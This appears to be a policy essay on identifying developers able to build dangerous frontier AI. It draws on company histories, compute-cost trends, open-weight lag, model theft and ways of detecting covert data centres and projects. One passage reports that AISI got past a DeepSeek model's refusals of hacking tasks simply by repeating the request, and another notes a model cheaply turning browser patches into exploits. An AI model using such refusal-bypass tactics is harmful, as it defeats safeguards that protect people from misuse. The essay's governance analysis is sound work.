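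Between April and June 2026, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba all released models that score between 149 and 155. The leaders had first reached those scores roughly four to nine months earlier. Of the six developers, the 2020 survey and the 2022 ranking had listed only Meta. If latecomers can be dangerous too, a list of the three leaders would be incomplete within a year.

Baum reported that all the larger projects of 2017 were in the United States or an allied country, and suggested that this could make policy simpler. The three record-holders are still all in the United States or an allied country. But five of the eleven developers in the table are Chinese, and none of them was among the five Chinese projects on the 2020 list, which were Baidu, Tencent, two projects at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a programmer's project on GitHub.

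### Anthropic

When Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek each appeared, an observer could have checked who the founders were, how much money they had, and whether they had chips, instead of relying on an old list.

The departure of Anthropic's founders from OpenAI was the earliest warning sign, more than three years before Claude 3 Opus took the lead. In December 2020, OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving. Several colleagues who had worked on GPT-3 left around the same time, and in May 2021 the group announced Anthropic, with $124 million in funding. They had just built the strongest language model in the world and could presumably build another.

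Anthropic raised another $580 million in April 2022, mostly from companies belonging to the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, and this funding confirmed the earlier sign. Tracking chips would have given little warning, because Anthropic used other companies' data centres rather than building its own.

Even so, an observer could easily have misclassified Anthropic, which called itself a safety and research company and did not release its chatbot, Claude, until March 2023. Fitzgerald and colleagues had put two other organisations that worked on AI safety in their appendix because they judged that neither was trying to build AGI. They were right about those two, but the same reasoning applied to Anthropic in 2021 might have excluded a future leader, even though a company that wants to study the safety of the strongest models has a reason to build them.

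### xAI

All three signs were visible in xAI's case. Its founder, Elon Musk, had co-founded OpenAI and was one of the world's richest people. In April 2023, journalists reported that he had registered an AI company the month before and had bought about 10,000 graphics processors, the chips that developers use for training. In July he introduced a founding team with researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Grok 3 came out in February 2025, so the press reports gave 22 months' warning.

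Musk's registration of the company and the chip purchase were better evidence of what he would do than his public statements. In March 2023, the month he registered the company, he signed an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

xAI's chips and money were evidence that it would get close to the frontier, but not that it would take the lead. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, and that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-5, which came out a month later. If these estimates are right, and Epoch AI calls both speculative, xAI used more than seven times as much compute for a model that scores 3 points lower. An analyst who ranked developers by training compute alone would have put the wrong company first.

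### DeepSeek

DeepSeek surprised far more people, although there had been signs of it too. It grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI to trade shares. By 2021 the fund had a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, then among the best available, and in April 2023 it announced that it would set up a separate organisation to work on AGI. DeepSeek released its R1 model 21 months later, in January 2025. A week after the release, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in a day, as investors wondered whether developers would need fewer chips than expected.

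Few AI researchers abroad had heard of DeepSeek's founder, the investor Liang Wenfeng, and much of his staff had recently graduated from Chinese universities. The hedge fund paid for everything, so there was no outside fundraising to notice. The chips were therefore the best early sign, but an observer had to think of looking at a hedge fund and read about the chips in Chinese. DeepSeek became much easier to identify after April 2023, because it openly stated that AGI was its goal and published strong models throughout 2024. Most of the investors who were shocked in January 2025 had not been following it.

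No single sign would have identified all three companies early. A watch list based on founders would have caught Anthropic in 2020 and xAI in 2023 but missed DeepSeek. One based on large chip purchases would have caught DeepSeek first and might have missed Anthropic. An agency would have done best to list every organisation that showed any of the signs, though this would have raised more false alarms. High-Flyer was one of many firms that bought chips before 2021, and most of the others never tried to build a frontier model.

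Still, all three companies announced themselves between 19 and 33 months before they reached the frontier. An agency that updated its list every year and followed announcements in Chinese could have included each of them in time. The two GCRI surveys were three years apart, long enough for a company like xAI or DeepSeek to go from nothing to within a few months of the leaders.

### Forecasts of which company will lead

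Few forecasters have made predictions that others can score about which company will be ahead. The large surveys of AI researchers have mostly asked when AI will match human abilities. Fitzgerald and colleagues cite a 2011 survey that did ask AGI experts about developers, but only about whether companies, open-source communities or the American military would be the best place to develop AGI, and the experts disagreed. They also cite a 2009 analysis that concluded AGI could come from either China or the West.

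On Polymarket, a prediction market, people can bet directly on which company will have the best AI model at the end of a given month. These bets have usually depended on a public leaderboard, where people compare answers from two chatbots without knowing which model wrote each one. The leaderboard makes the bets easy to settle, but it measures popularity with users, which is only loosely related to dangerous capability.

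On the day OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, bettors swung sharply from OpenAI to Google, even though GPT-5 set a new record on Epoch AI's index. The bettors may have been right about the leaderboard, but someone who used their odds to find the most capable model would have picked the wrong company.

As with the nuclear forecasts, a simple rule can score well here. By Epoch AI's dates, OpenAI had the leading model at eight of the nine month-ends from September 2024 to May 2025, and Google had it at the other. A forecaster who always answered "OpenAI" would have been right 89% of the time.

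The Brier score is a common way to grade such forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the probability given and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gave OpenAI a 70% chance every month. The average score would be

(8 × 0.3² + 1 × 0.7²) / 9 ≈ 0.13.

Giving OpenAI one chance in three, as if the top three companies were equally likely, would score 0.41. Always giving it 100% would score 0.11, the best of the three. A market would have to score below 0.11 over these months to show that its forecasts were better than always picking the usual winner. Nine months is much too short to recommend that rule, though, and always giving Google 100% would have scored very badly.

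Forecasts that look several years ahead would be more useful for governance, and the simeon_c post is still one of the clearest examples. It gives a probability that "an organisation already trying" will build AGI first, so the forecast will count as correct if any of perhaps 15 companies does. It gives no separate probabilities for OpenAI, DeepMind or the others, so we can't use it to judge how well the author could predict which of them would be first.

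### The newest companies

Several well-known researchers have founded companies since then, and anyone compiling a list today would have to decide whether to include them. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, announced Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. Yann LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, and David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. Investors have put very large sums into these companies, in some cases before they had a product to sell.

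Six of the best-known companies that leading researchers founded or joined at the start between 2021 and 2023 provide a rough precedent: Anthropic, Adept, Inflection, Character, Mistral and xAI. Three of the six are among the eleven leading developers of late 2026, and one has held the lead. If the new companies do about as well, listing all of them would produce a false alarm about half the time, a far lower rate than for the 72 projects in GCRI's survey. But the six are hand-picked, and people tend to forget companies that failed early, so the true rate is probably higher.

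Some of the new companies are harder to follow than the earlier ones were. Safe Superintelligence said at the start that it would release nothing before its first product, a safe superintelligence. Epoch AI and the prediction markets can only rank models that outsiders can test or whose developers publish results, so a company that kept to such a plan could reach the frontier without appearing in any ranking.

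LeCun and Silver are also pursuing different methods from those of today's leaders. LeCun argues that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, and wants to build systems that learn how the physical world works. Silver wants systems to learn mainly from their own experience instead of from human writing. Most AI companies have instead spent heavily on language models. If either LeCun or Silver is right, the leaders' accumulated techniques will be less useful, and a newcomer will find it easier to overtake them than xAI or DeepSeek did.

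## Cost evidence: how many organisations can build a frontier model

Any company that wants to train a frontier model needs chips, electricity, skilled staff and a great deal of money. Someone who knows how much of each a training run takes can identify possible developers by whether they could obtain enough, rather than from a list of names that goes out of date as new companies form. This works best for the largest training runs and less well for capabilities that already exist, because reproducing a capability soon costs much less than achieving it first.

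### What a training run needs

Suppose a developer plans a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022 that can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and gets 40% of that speed in practice. To finish in 100 days it needs about 29,000 chips. With cooling and other equipment they might draw 1.4 kilowatts each, or about 40 megawatts in total. At $40,000 a chip, including servers and cables, the hardware costs about $1.2 billion. If the developer can rent the chips at $2 an hour instead, the run costs about $140 million. (Prices vary, and newer chips do more work for the money, so these figures are only a rough guide.)

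Some training runs are already several times larger. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 3. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), hardware spending for the largest run has grown about threefold a year. Companies were building chip clusters costing around $10 billion at the time, and the largest would cost $200 billion by 2030 if the trend continued.

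*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) breaks down the full cost of developing several models, including the experiments before the final run. Hardware accounted for 47–64% of the cost, staff (including equity) for 29–49% and energy for 2–6%. Although energy is a small part of the cost, a developer may still be unable to get enough electricity. Epoch AI lowered its investment forecasts for 2030 because the training runs they implied would together have needed an unreasonable amount of power.

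A rich organisation also needs talented researchers to build a frontier model. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that training with so much compute is a difficult engineering problem, so having the chips does not guarantee a powerful model.

### Counting models and developers

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Another 22 might have passed it. The 33 came from only 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them.

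Seven of the 12 are among the 11 leading developers of late 2026. As a watch list, the threshold therefore has a recall of 64% and a precision of 58%, while the full 2020 survey and 2022 ranking each had a recall of 27%. However, this comparison overstates the threshold's advantage, because six of the seven were already near the frontier when Epoch AI made its count.

The four it missed were DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Xiaomi. Alibaba probably passed the threshold a few months later, but DeepSeek and Moonshot came close to the frontier without passing the threshold. Epoch AI estimates 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A lower threshold would have caught both, along with many models that are no cause for concern. As of May 2025, Epoch AI counted at least 324 models above 10²³ FLOP.

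Looking only at who had chips would have missed even more. Epoch AI thoroughly searched the recent models of seven companies known to have enough hardware for large-scale training: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. All except Microsoft had a model on the final list, but so did six other developers, including Anthropic, which used other companies' data centres.

Outsiders also have trouble measuring training compute, since many developers do not publish it. Epoch AI can estimate it from a model's test results, but when it tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI's table of May 2026 gives no figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. To apply the criterion reliably, an agency would need developers to report their compute.

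The number of models above any fixed compute threshold will probably grow quickly. In its 2025 forecast, Epoch AI estimated the size of the largest training run in each future year, assumed that other models would be distributed below it in roughly the pattern seen since 2010, and counted how many would exceed the threshold. On its median assumptions, there will be about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. Its more conservative and more aggressive scenarios give a range of about 10 to 80 models for 2027 and 61 to 528 for 2030.

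These model counts are a poor guide to the number of developers. At the mid-2025 ratio of 2.75 models per developer, 235 models would mean about 85 developers, but 20 companies could also produce them by training about a dozen each.

A relative threshold would cover far fewer models. In the median scenario, only 11 models in 2030 have more than a tenth of the training compute of that year's largest run, though the other scenarios give 3 and 56. A rule for the largest runs might therefore continue to cover only a few companies. A fixed compute threshold would cover more models each year, but it would also miss more models with a given dangerous capability as methods improve.

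### How fast an old capability gets cheaper

Pilz and colleagues describe the cost of a capability as depending on hardware prices, which determine how much compute a dollar buys, and algorithms, which determine how much performance that compute produces. Over time, hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

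Estimates of how fast algorithms improve differ widely. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match a famous image classifier from 2012 fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, halving every 16 months. For more recent systems, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives an improvement of 3x a year, meaning a developer needs a third as much compute each year for the same result. But this figure is near the fast end of the research it is derived from, which found a tenfold improvement every two to five years, or about 1.6x to 3.2x a year.

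*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) arrives at about 6x. It combines many tests into one capability score, C, and relates the score to training compute, F, by

C = k log F + b,

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the methods. To estimate k, it compares models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same methods, which gives an average of 0.168. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. The same score therefore required less compute each year by a factor of

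e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

The result depends heavily on which of Meta's models one uses. The first Llama family gives 5x a year, Llama 2 gives 4x and Llama 3.1 gives 20x. With statistical uncertainty included, the range is from 1x (no improvement) to 50x.

If training a model with some capability costs $100 million today, and that cost falls by the same factor every year, the number of years until it costs $1 million is log 100 divided by the log of that factor.

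| Improvement per year | Basis | Years from $100 million to $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7x | Hernandez and Brown, image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 8.9 |
| 3x | *International AI Safety Report* | 4.2 |
| 6x | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, central estimate | 2.6 |
| 50x | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, top of its range | 1.2 |

Even at 60x a year, which is above that range, the wait would be 1.1 years. The difference between 3x and 6x matters more to a government, because it determines whether the capability becomes cheap within one electoral term.

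Cheaper hardware shortens these times somewhat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that compute per dollar grows about 1.3x a year. Including this growth reduces the 4.2 years to 3.4 and the 2.6 years to 2.2.

The times in the table apply to the cost of compute. The full cost of a project will fall more slowly, because staff do not get cheaper in the same way. If $40 million of the original $100 million went on salaries and shares, the same team would still cost $40 million even if compute were free. A latecomer would probably need fewer people, since it would know that the capability was possible and perhaps which method worked.

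The savings can be large. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores 148 on Epoch AI's index. GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150 but used about 11 times as much training compute. The compute figure for GPT-5 is speculative, so the comparison is not a reliable basis for estimating a yearly rate of savings. At the same $2 an hour, the chips for Kimi K2.5's training run would have cost roughly $8 million, which thousands of companies could afford.

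### Published models, copied outputs and theft

An organisation can avoid the cost of training if somebody else publishes a capable model. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been on average four months behind the best closed ones since January, and 8 points behind on its index. It measured the lag by taking the best open-weight model available each day and finding the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag rises to six months if the open-weight model has to score higher than the leading model did on that earlier date.

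Both figures may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise public test scores, and the leading companies do not always release their best models. The lag has been fairly stable. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking skills alone. It tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, the model did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released just under seven months earlier. AISI therefore puts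 the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

AISI does not claim that the lag will keep shrinking. Two closed models from April 2026 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen, and it could not tell whether open-weight models would soon match them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which uses a different measure, gives a lag of six to seven months for hacking in October 2026.

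Once a model is public, using it can be very cheap. That month, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, another open-weight model from Z.ai, could turn published Firefox browser fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates. A threshold for training compute would not identify people who do this, because they don't train a model.

A developer can also train its own model to imitate the outputs of a better one, which is called distillation. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* mentions OpenAI's suggestion that DeepSeek did this to build R1. The imitator still needs its own compute, but it can skip some of the work that produced the original. This makes efficiency harder to measure, since the imitator's low training cost leaves out what the first company spent.

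A more direct route is to steal a trained model, since its parameters fit in a file of a few terabytes that anyone with unrestricted access can easily copy. A team at the RAND Corporation has defined five levels of security for such files. The highest level must withstand state organisations with a thousand or more staff, which might recruit an employee, tamper with hardware or infer details of a model from its data centre's electricity use. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, told AI Frontiers that nobody has a reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that outsiders cannot extract its parameters. Running a stolen model takes far fewer chips than training it.

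### Bergal's four conditions

As a capability gets cheaper, the world moves closer to the scenario Bergal described in 2020, in which very many people can build dangerous AI before anyone has built safe AI. She gave four conditions that would make this scenario particularly likely, and there is now some evidence on each.

Bergal's first condition is that safe AGI is considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI. This is untested, since nobody has built either. The limited evidence comes from current models, where safety is easier to remove than to add. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. This is evidence about people misusing a model, though, and Bergal was mainly concerned with AGI that is dangerous in itself.

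The second is that software limits progress more than compute does. Recent evidence suggests that both matter about equally. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the frontier score rises by 0.55 a year, and would rise by about 0.3 if methods improved but compute stayed the same. The estimate of 0.3 could be as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.5, so software might account for anything from a fifth of the progress to nearly all of it.

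The third condition is that individuals' compute grows quickly and that unsafe AGI is a more straightforward extension of existing techniques than safe AGI is. Hardware prices give little support to the first part. If the compute that a fixed sum buys grows 1.3x a year, it grows less than fourfold in five years, while Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has been growing 4.6x a year. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year, but this finding is about running models, not training them. Training Kimi K2.5 on a single H100 would take about 460 years.

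But that number could fall fast. If algorithms improve by 3x to 6x a year and hardware by 1.3x, a single chip bought three to four and a half years from now could train a model as good as Kimi K2.5 in one year. This assumes that efficiency improves as much for small training runs as for large ones, which nobody has tested properly. An individual at home could then match a model from early 2026, but not the leading companies' models at that later date. Researchers still dispute the second part of the condition, and some, like LeCun, do not expect existing techniques to lead to AGI at all.

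The evidence is strongest for Bergal's last condition, that organisations cannot keep software secret for long. Open-weight developers have stayed within months of the leaders for years, and several companies reproduced o1's method soon after OpenAI announced it. However, the developers who caught up were companies with skilled staff and thousands of chips. Their success shows that secrets leak to well-equipped rivals, but it is much weaker evidence of what a lone programmer could do with the same information.

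So Bergal's scenario is plausible within several years for capabilities at about today's level. For capabilities beyond today's frontier, it is more likely for now that dozens of organisations, rather than very many people, can build dangerous AI. Dozens would still be too many for an agreement among a few companies to cover.

### Who gets there first

The usual reply to Bergal is that the first dangerous system will come from a large developer anyway, and Pilz and colleagues provide the best argument for this. When methods improve, small developers can afford what only large ones could before (the access effect), but large ones can also do more with their money (the performance effect). Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on compute, a follower spends $10 million, and efficiency triples every year for both. After 4.2 years the follower can build what the leader can build now. By then the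 leader gets 100 times as much effective compute from the same $1 billion, and if it has also tripled its spending every year, its effective compute has grown 10,000-fold.

If dangerous capabilities require high performance, the leading developer will usually have them first. Pilz and colleagues conclude that supervising the large investors would deal with the most severe risks, at least for a time, and would let others prepare before the capabilities spread. Open-weight models lag the frontier by about half a year in hacking, which gives an idea of how long that time might be.

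However, the first organisation to have a capability may not be the first to cause harm with it. In a discussion of Bergal's post, one commenter suggested that each organisation able to build AGI might have only a 1% chance of building an unaligned one, meaning one with goals its makers did not intend. If these chances are independent, the first ten organisations would have about a 10% chance of producing an unaligned AGI between them, and it would take 69 to reach an even chance. The dangerous developer would then probably be a latecomer. If the chance were 20% each, three organisations would be enough for a roughly even chance, and a list of the leaders would probably include the dangerous one. Another commenter thought 1% was far too optimistic. He had met two people who considered building AGI one of their important goals, and one of them had said he was prepared to walk over bodies to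 do it.

A new method that needs far less compute could also undermine the argument. According to another comment on Bergal's post, a result that takes the world's biggest cluster today may stay expensive for a couple of years if it uses a well-known algorithm, because people have already found most of the shortcuts. If the algorithm is new, nobody has looked for shortcuts yet, and the cost may fall sharply within a year. An agency that assumed the average rate of 3x or 6x would then expect the capability to spread much later than it did.

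A cheap new method does not automatically favour small developers. If it becomes public and works better with more compute, large companies can adopt it and regain the lead. Something like this happened with o1's method, which DeepSeek reproduced within months without ever taking the lead.

A small developer would have a better chance if it kept the method secret, or if more compute did not help much. Pilz and colleagues note that many tasks have a performance ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so spending a billion dollars on the problem would gain almost nothing. If some dangerous task, such as finding a usable design for a particular weapon, has a similar ceiling, a cheap model that reaches the ceiling is as dangerous as an expensive one, and its developer could stay far below any compute threshold that governments now use.

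## Physical and human signs of an undeclared project

A developer that works in secret still needs buildings, electricity, chips and skilled people. Outsiders can watch for all of these, even though the developer will not appear on a list compiled from announcements or report its training compute to a regulator. Their chances of detecting a project depend mostly on its size, but also on whether they look in the right place and understand what they find.

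### Buildings and cooling equipment

The chips in a large data centre give off so much heat that the cooling equipment usually stands outside, on the roof or around the walls. Epoch AI's *Methodology* distinguishes data centres from warehouses in satellite images by their rows of cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation.

Epoch AI normally starts its search for a data centre from a tip, such as a press report, a company statement or a building permit. In one case, the *New York Times* alerted it to Amazon data centres in Mississippi. After reading that some were in Madison County, Epoch searched images of the county, found a large area of cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana.

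Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 American sites in November 2025, with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Data centers* now lists 96 sites, whose chips and other computing equipment can draw 15.1 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46% on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the rest is probably not secret, because Epoch AI concentrates on the United States and on sites that opened in 2024 or later, and acknowledges missing many data centres below 100 megawatts.

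To estimate a site's power, Epoch AI identifies the cooling units, counts them and their fans, and calculates how much heat they can remove. Where another figure was available, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. This range slightly overstates the method's accuracy, because Epoch AI had adjusted its model to fit those same figures. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The method can fail badly if the analyst mistakes one kind of equipment for another. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside to count, yet one can hold tens of thousands of chips.

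Even a perfect estimate of a site's computing capacity may not identify the developer using it. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has the computing capacity of about 199,000 H100 chips, but marks Google DeepMind as a speculative user. A developer that rents its chips, as Anthropic did, may have no building of its own to find, although requiring cloud providers to check their customers could help identify it.

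The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) examined two sites in detail: one in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and xAI's Colossus in Memphis. Images of the Ajman site from May 2024 show fenced construction yards, five months before the builder, Khazna, announced a data centre. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but images from that month show unfinished foundations, and steel was still going up in August. Aerial photographs of Colossus from spring 2025 show 35 gas turbines, although, according to the study, xAI had permission for 15.

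In both cases the observers already knew where to look. According to the study, finding even a very large data centre without that knowledge may not be feasible, because the buildings can look too generic.

The Ajman images also illustrate how late the distinctive signs of a data center appear. Builders first clear the land, lay foundations, put up steel and add a roof, as they would for any large building. They install the cooling equipment and substations near the end, shortly before the site opens. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in less than two years. An observer with a tip might therefore have well over a year's warning, while one who had to wait for the cooling fans to appear might have only months.

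### How small a site can satellites find?

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine how large a facility must be for each method of finding hidden chips to work. They conclude that outsiders can detect most unconcealed facilities with 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts, but that detection gets much harder below that size. They do not think anyone can confidently rule out a concealed facility with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger one would be difficult to hide.

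The 10-megawatt figure rests mainly on results from one program, which Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a small number, but smaller data centres should be harder to recognise because they have less need for large cooling towers. These towers make economic sense only above roughly 5 to 10 megawatts, and they look odd on a small building. A 1-megawatt site can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or a supermarket.

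The table compares these sizes with what a developer could train. It assumes each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, as in the earlier training-run example, and uses Epoch AI's compute estimates for the two models.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Appearance from above | Time to train Kimi K2.5 | Time to train GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | Very large cooling plant | 2 days | 19 days |
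| 10,000 | 10–13 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for the building's size | 17 days | 6 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 5½ months | 5 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | 4½ years | 52 years |

An agency that searched systematically would therefore be unlikely to miss a project on the scale of the largest training runs. A project just large enough to match an open-weight model from early 2026, such as Kimi K2.5, could be too small for satellites to pick out. That project would be largely pointless today, since anyone can download the model, but better algorithms will let a site of the same size train stronger models. Chip performance per watt is also growing, by about 1.6x a year according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. If that continues, a 10-megawatt site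 in five years will have about ten times the computing capacity of one today.

Recognising a data centre in a picture is also easier than finding one somewhere in a country. Suppose a country has a million large buildings, 500 of them data centres, and that the software recognises all 500 but wrongly flags 1% of the others. The software would produce about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than 5% of its alerts would be correct. An agency would need other evidence to shorten the list.

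### Electricity

A data centre draws power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. An agency with access to a utility's records could look for large, steady loads. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) adds that if inspectors can measure the energy reaching a known data centre, they can estimate how many operations its chips performed. This would help them check whether an owner had reported a large training run.

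Power records are most useful for finding big sites. A hundred thousand H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and estimates of the number of data centres worldwide above even 10 megawatts range from 335 to 1,325. An agency could investigate each of them. At 0.1 megawatts there are perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, as well as millions of ordinary commercial customers with similar demand.

A steady electrical load does not prove that a building contains AI chips, because cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and telephone exchanges also have one. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of which use hundreds of megawatts. An agency also cannot tell from the load whether AI chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. It needs the utility's cooperation or spies to obtain the data, so in a hostile country this sign is much less useful than a satellite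 image.

### Chip purchases

Chips are easiest to track at the factory, because one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think outsiders could probably trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, which would leave around a million unaccounted for.

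They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, but the limit is very loose. Colossus 2, the largest data centre by computing capacity in Epoch AI's list, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, so purchase records alone would not rule out a hidden site of similar size. Satellite images and power records almost certainly would, since Colossus 2 draws 946 megawatts. But they would help much less if the missing chips were spread across hundreds of small buildings.

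Chip purchases can give an early warning, as they could have with xAI and DeepSeek, because a developer needs chips before it can train anything. They do not reveal the buyer's purpose, however, since a buyer can use the same chips to train a frontier model, run someone else's or, as at High-Flyer, trade shares.

### Researchers who move or go quiet

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that AI research is harder to detect than the activities covered by earlier arms agreements, because it needs relatively few chips and little else that takes up space. The paper suggests looking for the people involved instead. An agency could search financial records for signs of hiring or rented chips, interview researchers and those close to them, or have its own agents pose as recruiters to see who would join an illegal project.

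Researchers' absence from journals can be a sign of a secret project, as when Flyorov inferred the American bomb project after noticing that physicists had stopped publishing. But researchers also stop publishing when they join a company that does not publish, have children or change careers. If an agency follows 5,000 researchers, and in one year 500 stop publishing for ordinary reasons and another 50 because they joined a secret project, only one in eleven of those who stopped would be working on the project.

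Several people leaving one team together, as Anthropic's founders did, is a stronger sign than one person leaving. Departures can draw attention to a project of almost any size, but only if the project hires people the agency already knows about, which DeepSeek mostly did not do.

### Whistleblowers

A person inside a project can explain what the developer is building, how well it works and whether the managers are ignoring warnings, none of which satellite images can show. The 2024 study of verification methods lists employees, contractors and local residents as possible whistleblowers. Residents would be more likely to notice turbines or construction than to know what a model can do.

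The chance of a leak should grow with the number of people who know about the project. If each of them independently has a 1% chance of telling an outsider in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 40% with 50 people and more than 99% with 500.

Those numbers look optimistic compared with Biopreparat's record. If 5,000 of its employees understood enough to expose it, and one defected after 15 years, that is one disclosure in 75,000 person-years. At that rate, a project with 500 informed staff would have less than a 1% chance of exposure in a year. The true rate depends on the country. A Soviet scientist who talked risked far more than an employee in California would, and his colleagues faced the same threats, so their decisions to stay silent were not independent. A lack of whistleblowers is therefore weak evidence that a country has no secret project, especially where speaking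 out is most dangerous.

Whistleblowers also need someone to tell, and the people who knew about the gene-edited babies often said they had not known whom to call. A secure channel would help, but it would probably also attract reports from people who are mistaken or angry with their employer, so someone would have to check each report.

### Would an intelligence agency recognise the project?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking very hard for promising AI projects, presumably because almost nobody thought superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) was close. He expected them to start once prestigious scientists thought it might be close.

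Bostrom thought following only the leading project would be fairly easy, because an agency could watch the few projects with the most resources. Preventing all unauthorised work would be much harder, since many small groups could make some progress. He believed an agency could identify most capable researchers from their papers, degrees and contacts, but might miss a project designed from the start to be secret. Finding out what such a project was really doing could require experts to read its code, and there would never be enough experts to examine many suspects.

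He also gave two reasons why an agency might see a project but not recognise its importance. Some breakthroughs are hard even for specialists to predict, and a government bureaucracy may be too rigid to grasp a development that outsiders already understand. The Smithsonian had a similar problem in 1903, when it reprinted Wilbur Wright's lecture while backing Langley.

Bostrom wrote that AI research needed only a personal computer, but training a frontier model now takes tens of thousands of chips, which makes the largest projects easier to find than he expected. His point still applies to early research on a new method, which may need little equipment and may not look important until the method works.

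### Estimates of the odds

Few people have published figures on how likely a covert project is to succeed or be found. The most detailed come from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, declare their computing capacity and let inspectors count chips.

The main estimate in *Additional research for Plan A*, as quoted in a reader's comment, is that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that China began diverting chips a year before the agreement and that both governments act competently. The comment also gives a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. A reply notes that this figure does not yet account for detection, but it is larger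 than Colossus 2 is today.

"Unambiguous evidence" is a demanding standard. An agency could have strong suspicions, and even have put the right building on a short list, long before it had proof that would convince other governments. The Japanese police were in this position with Aum Shinrikyo in early 1995.

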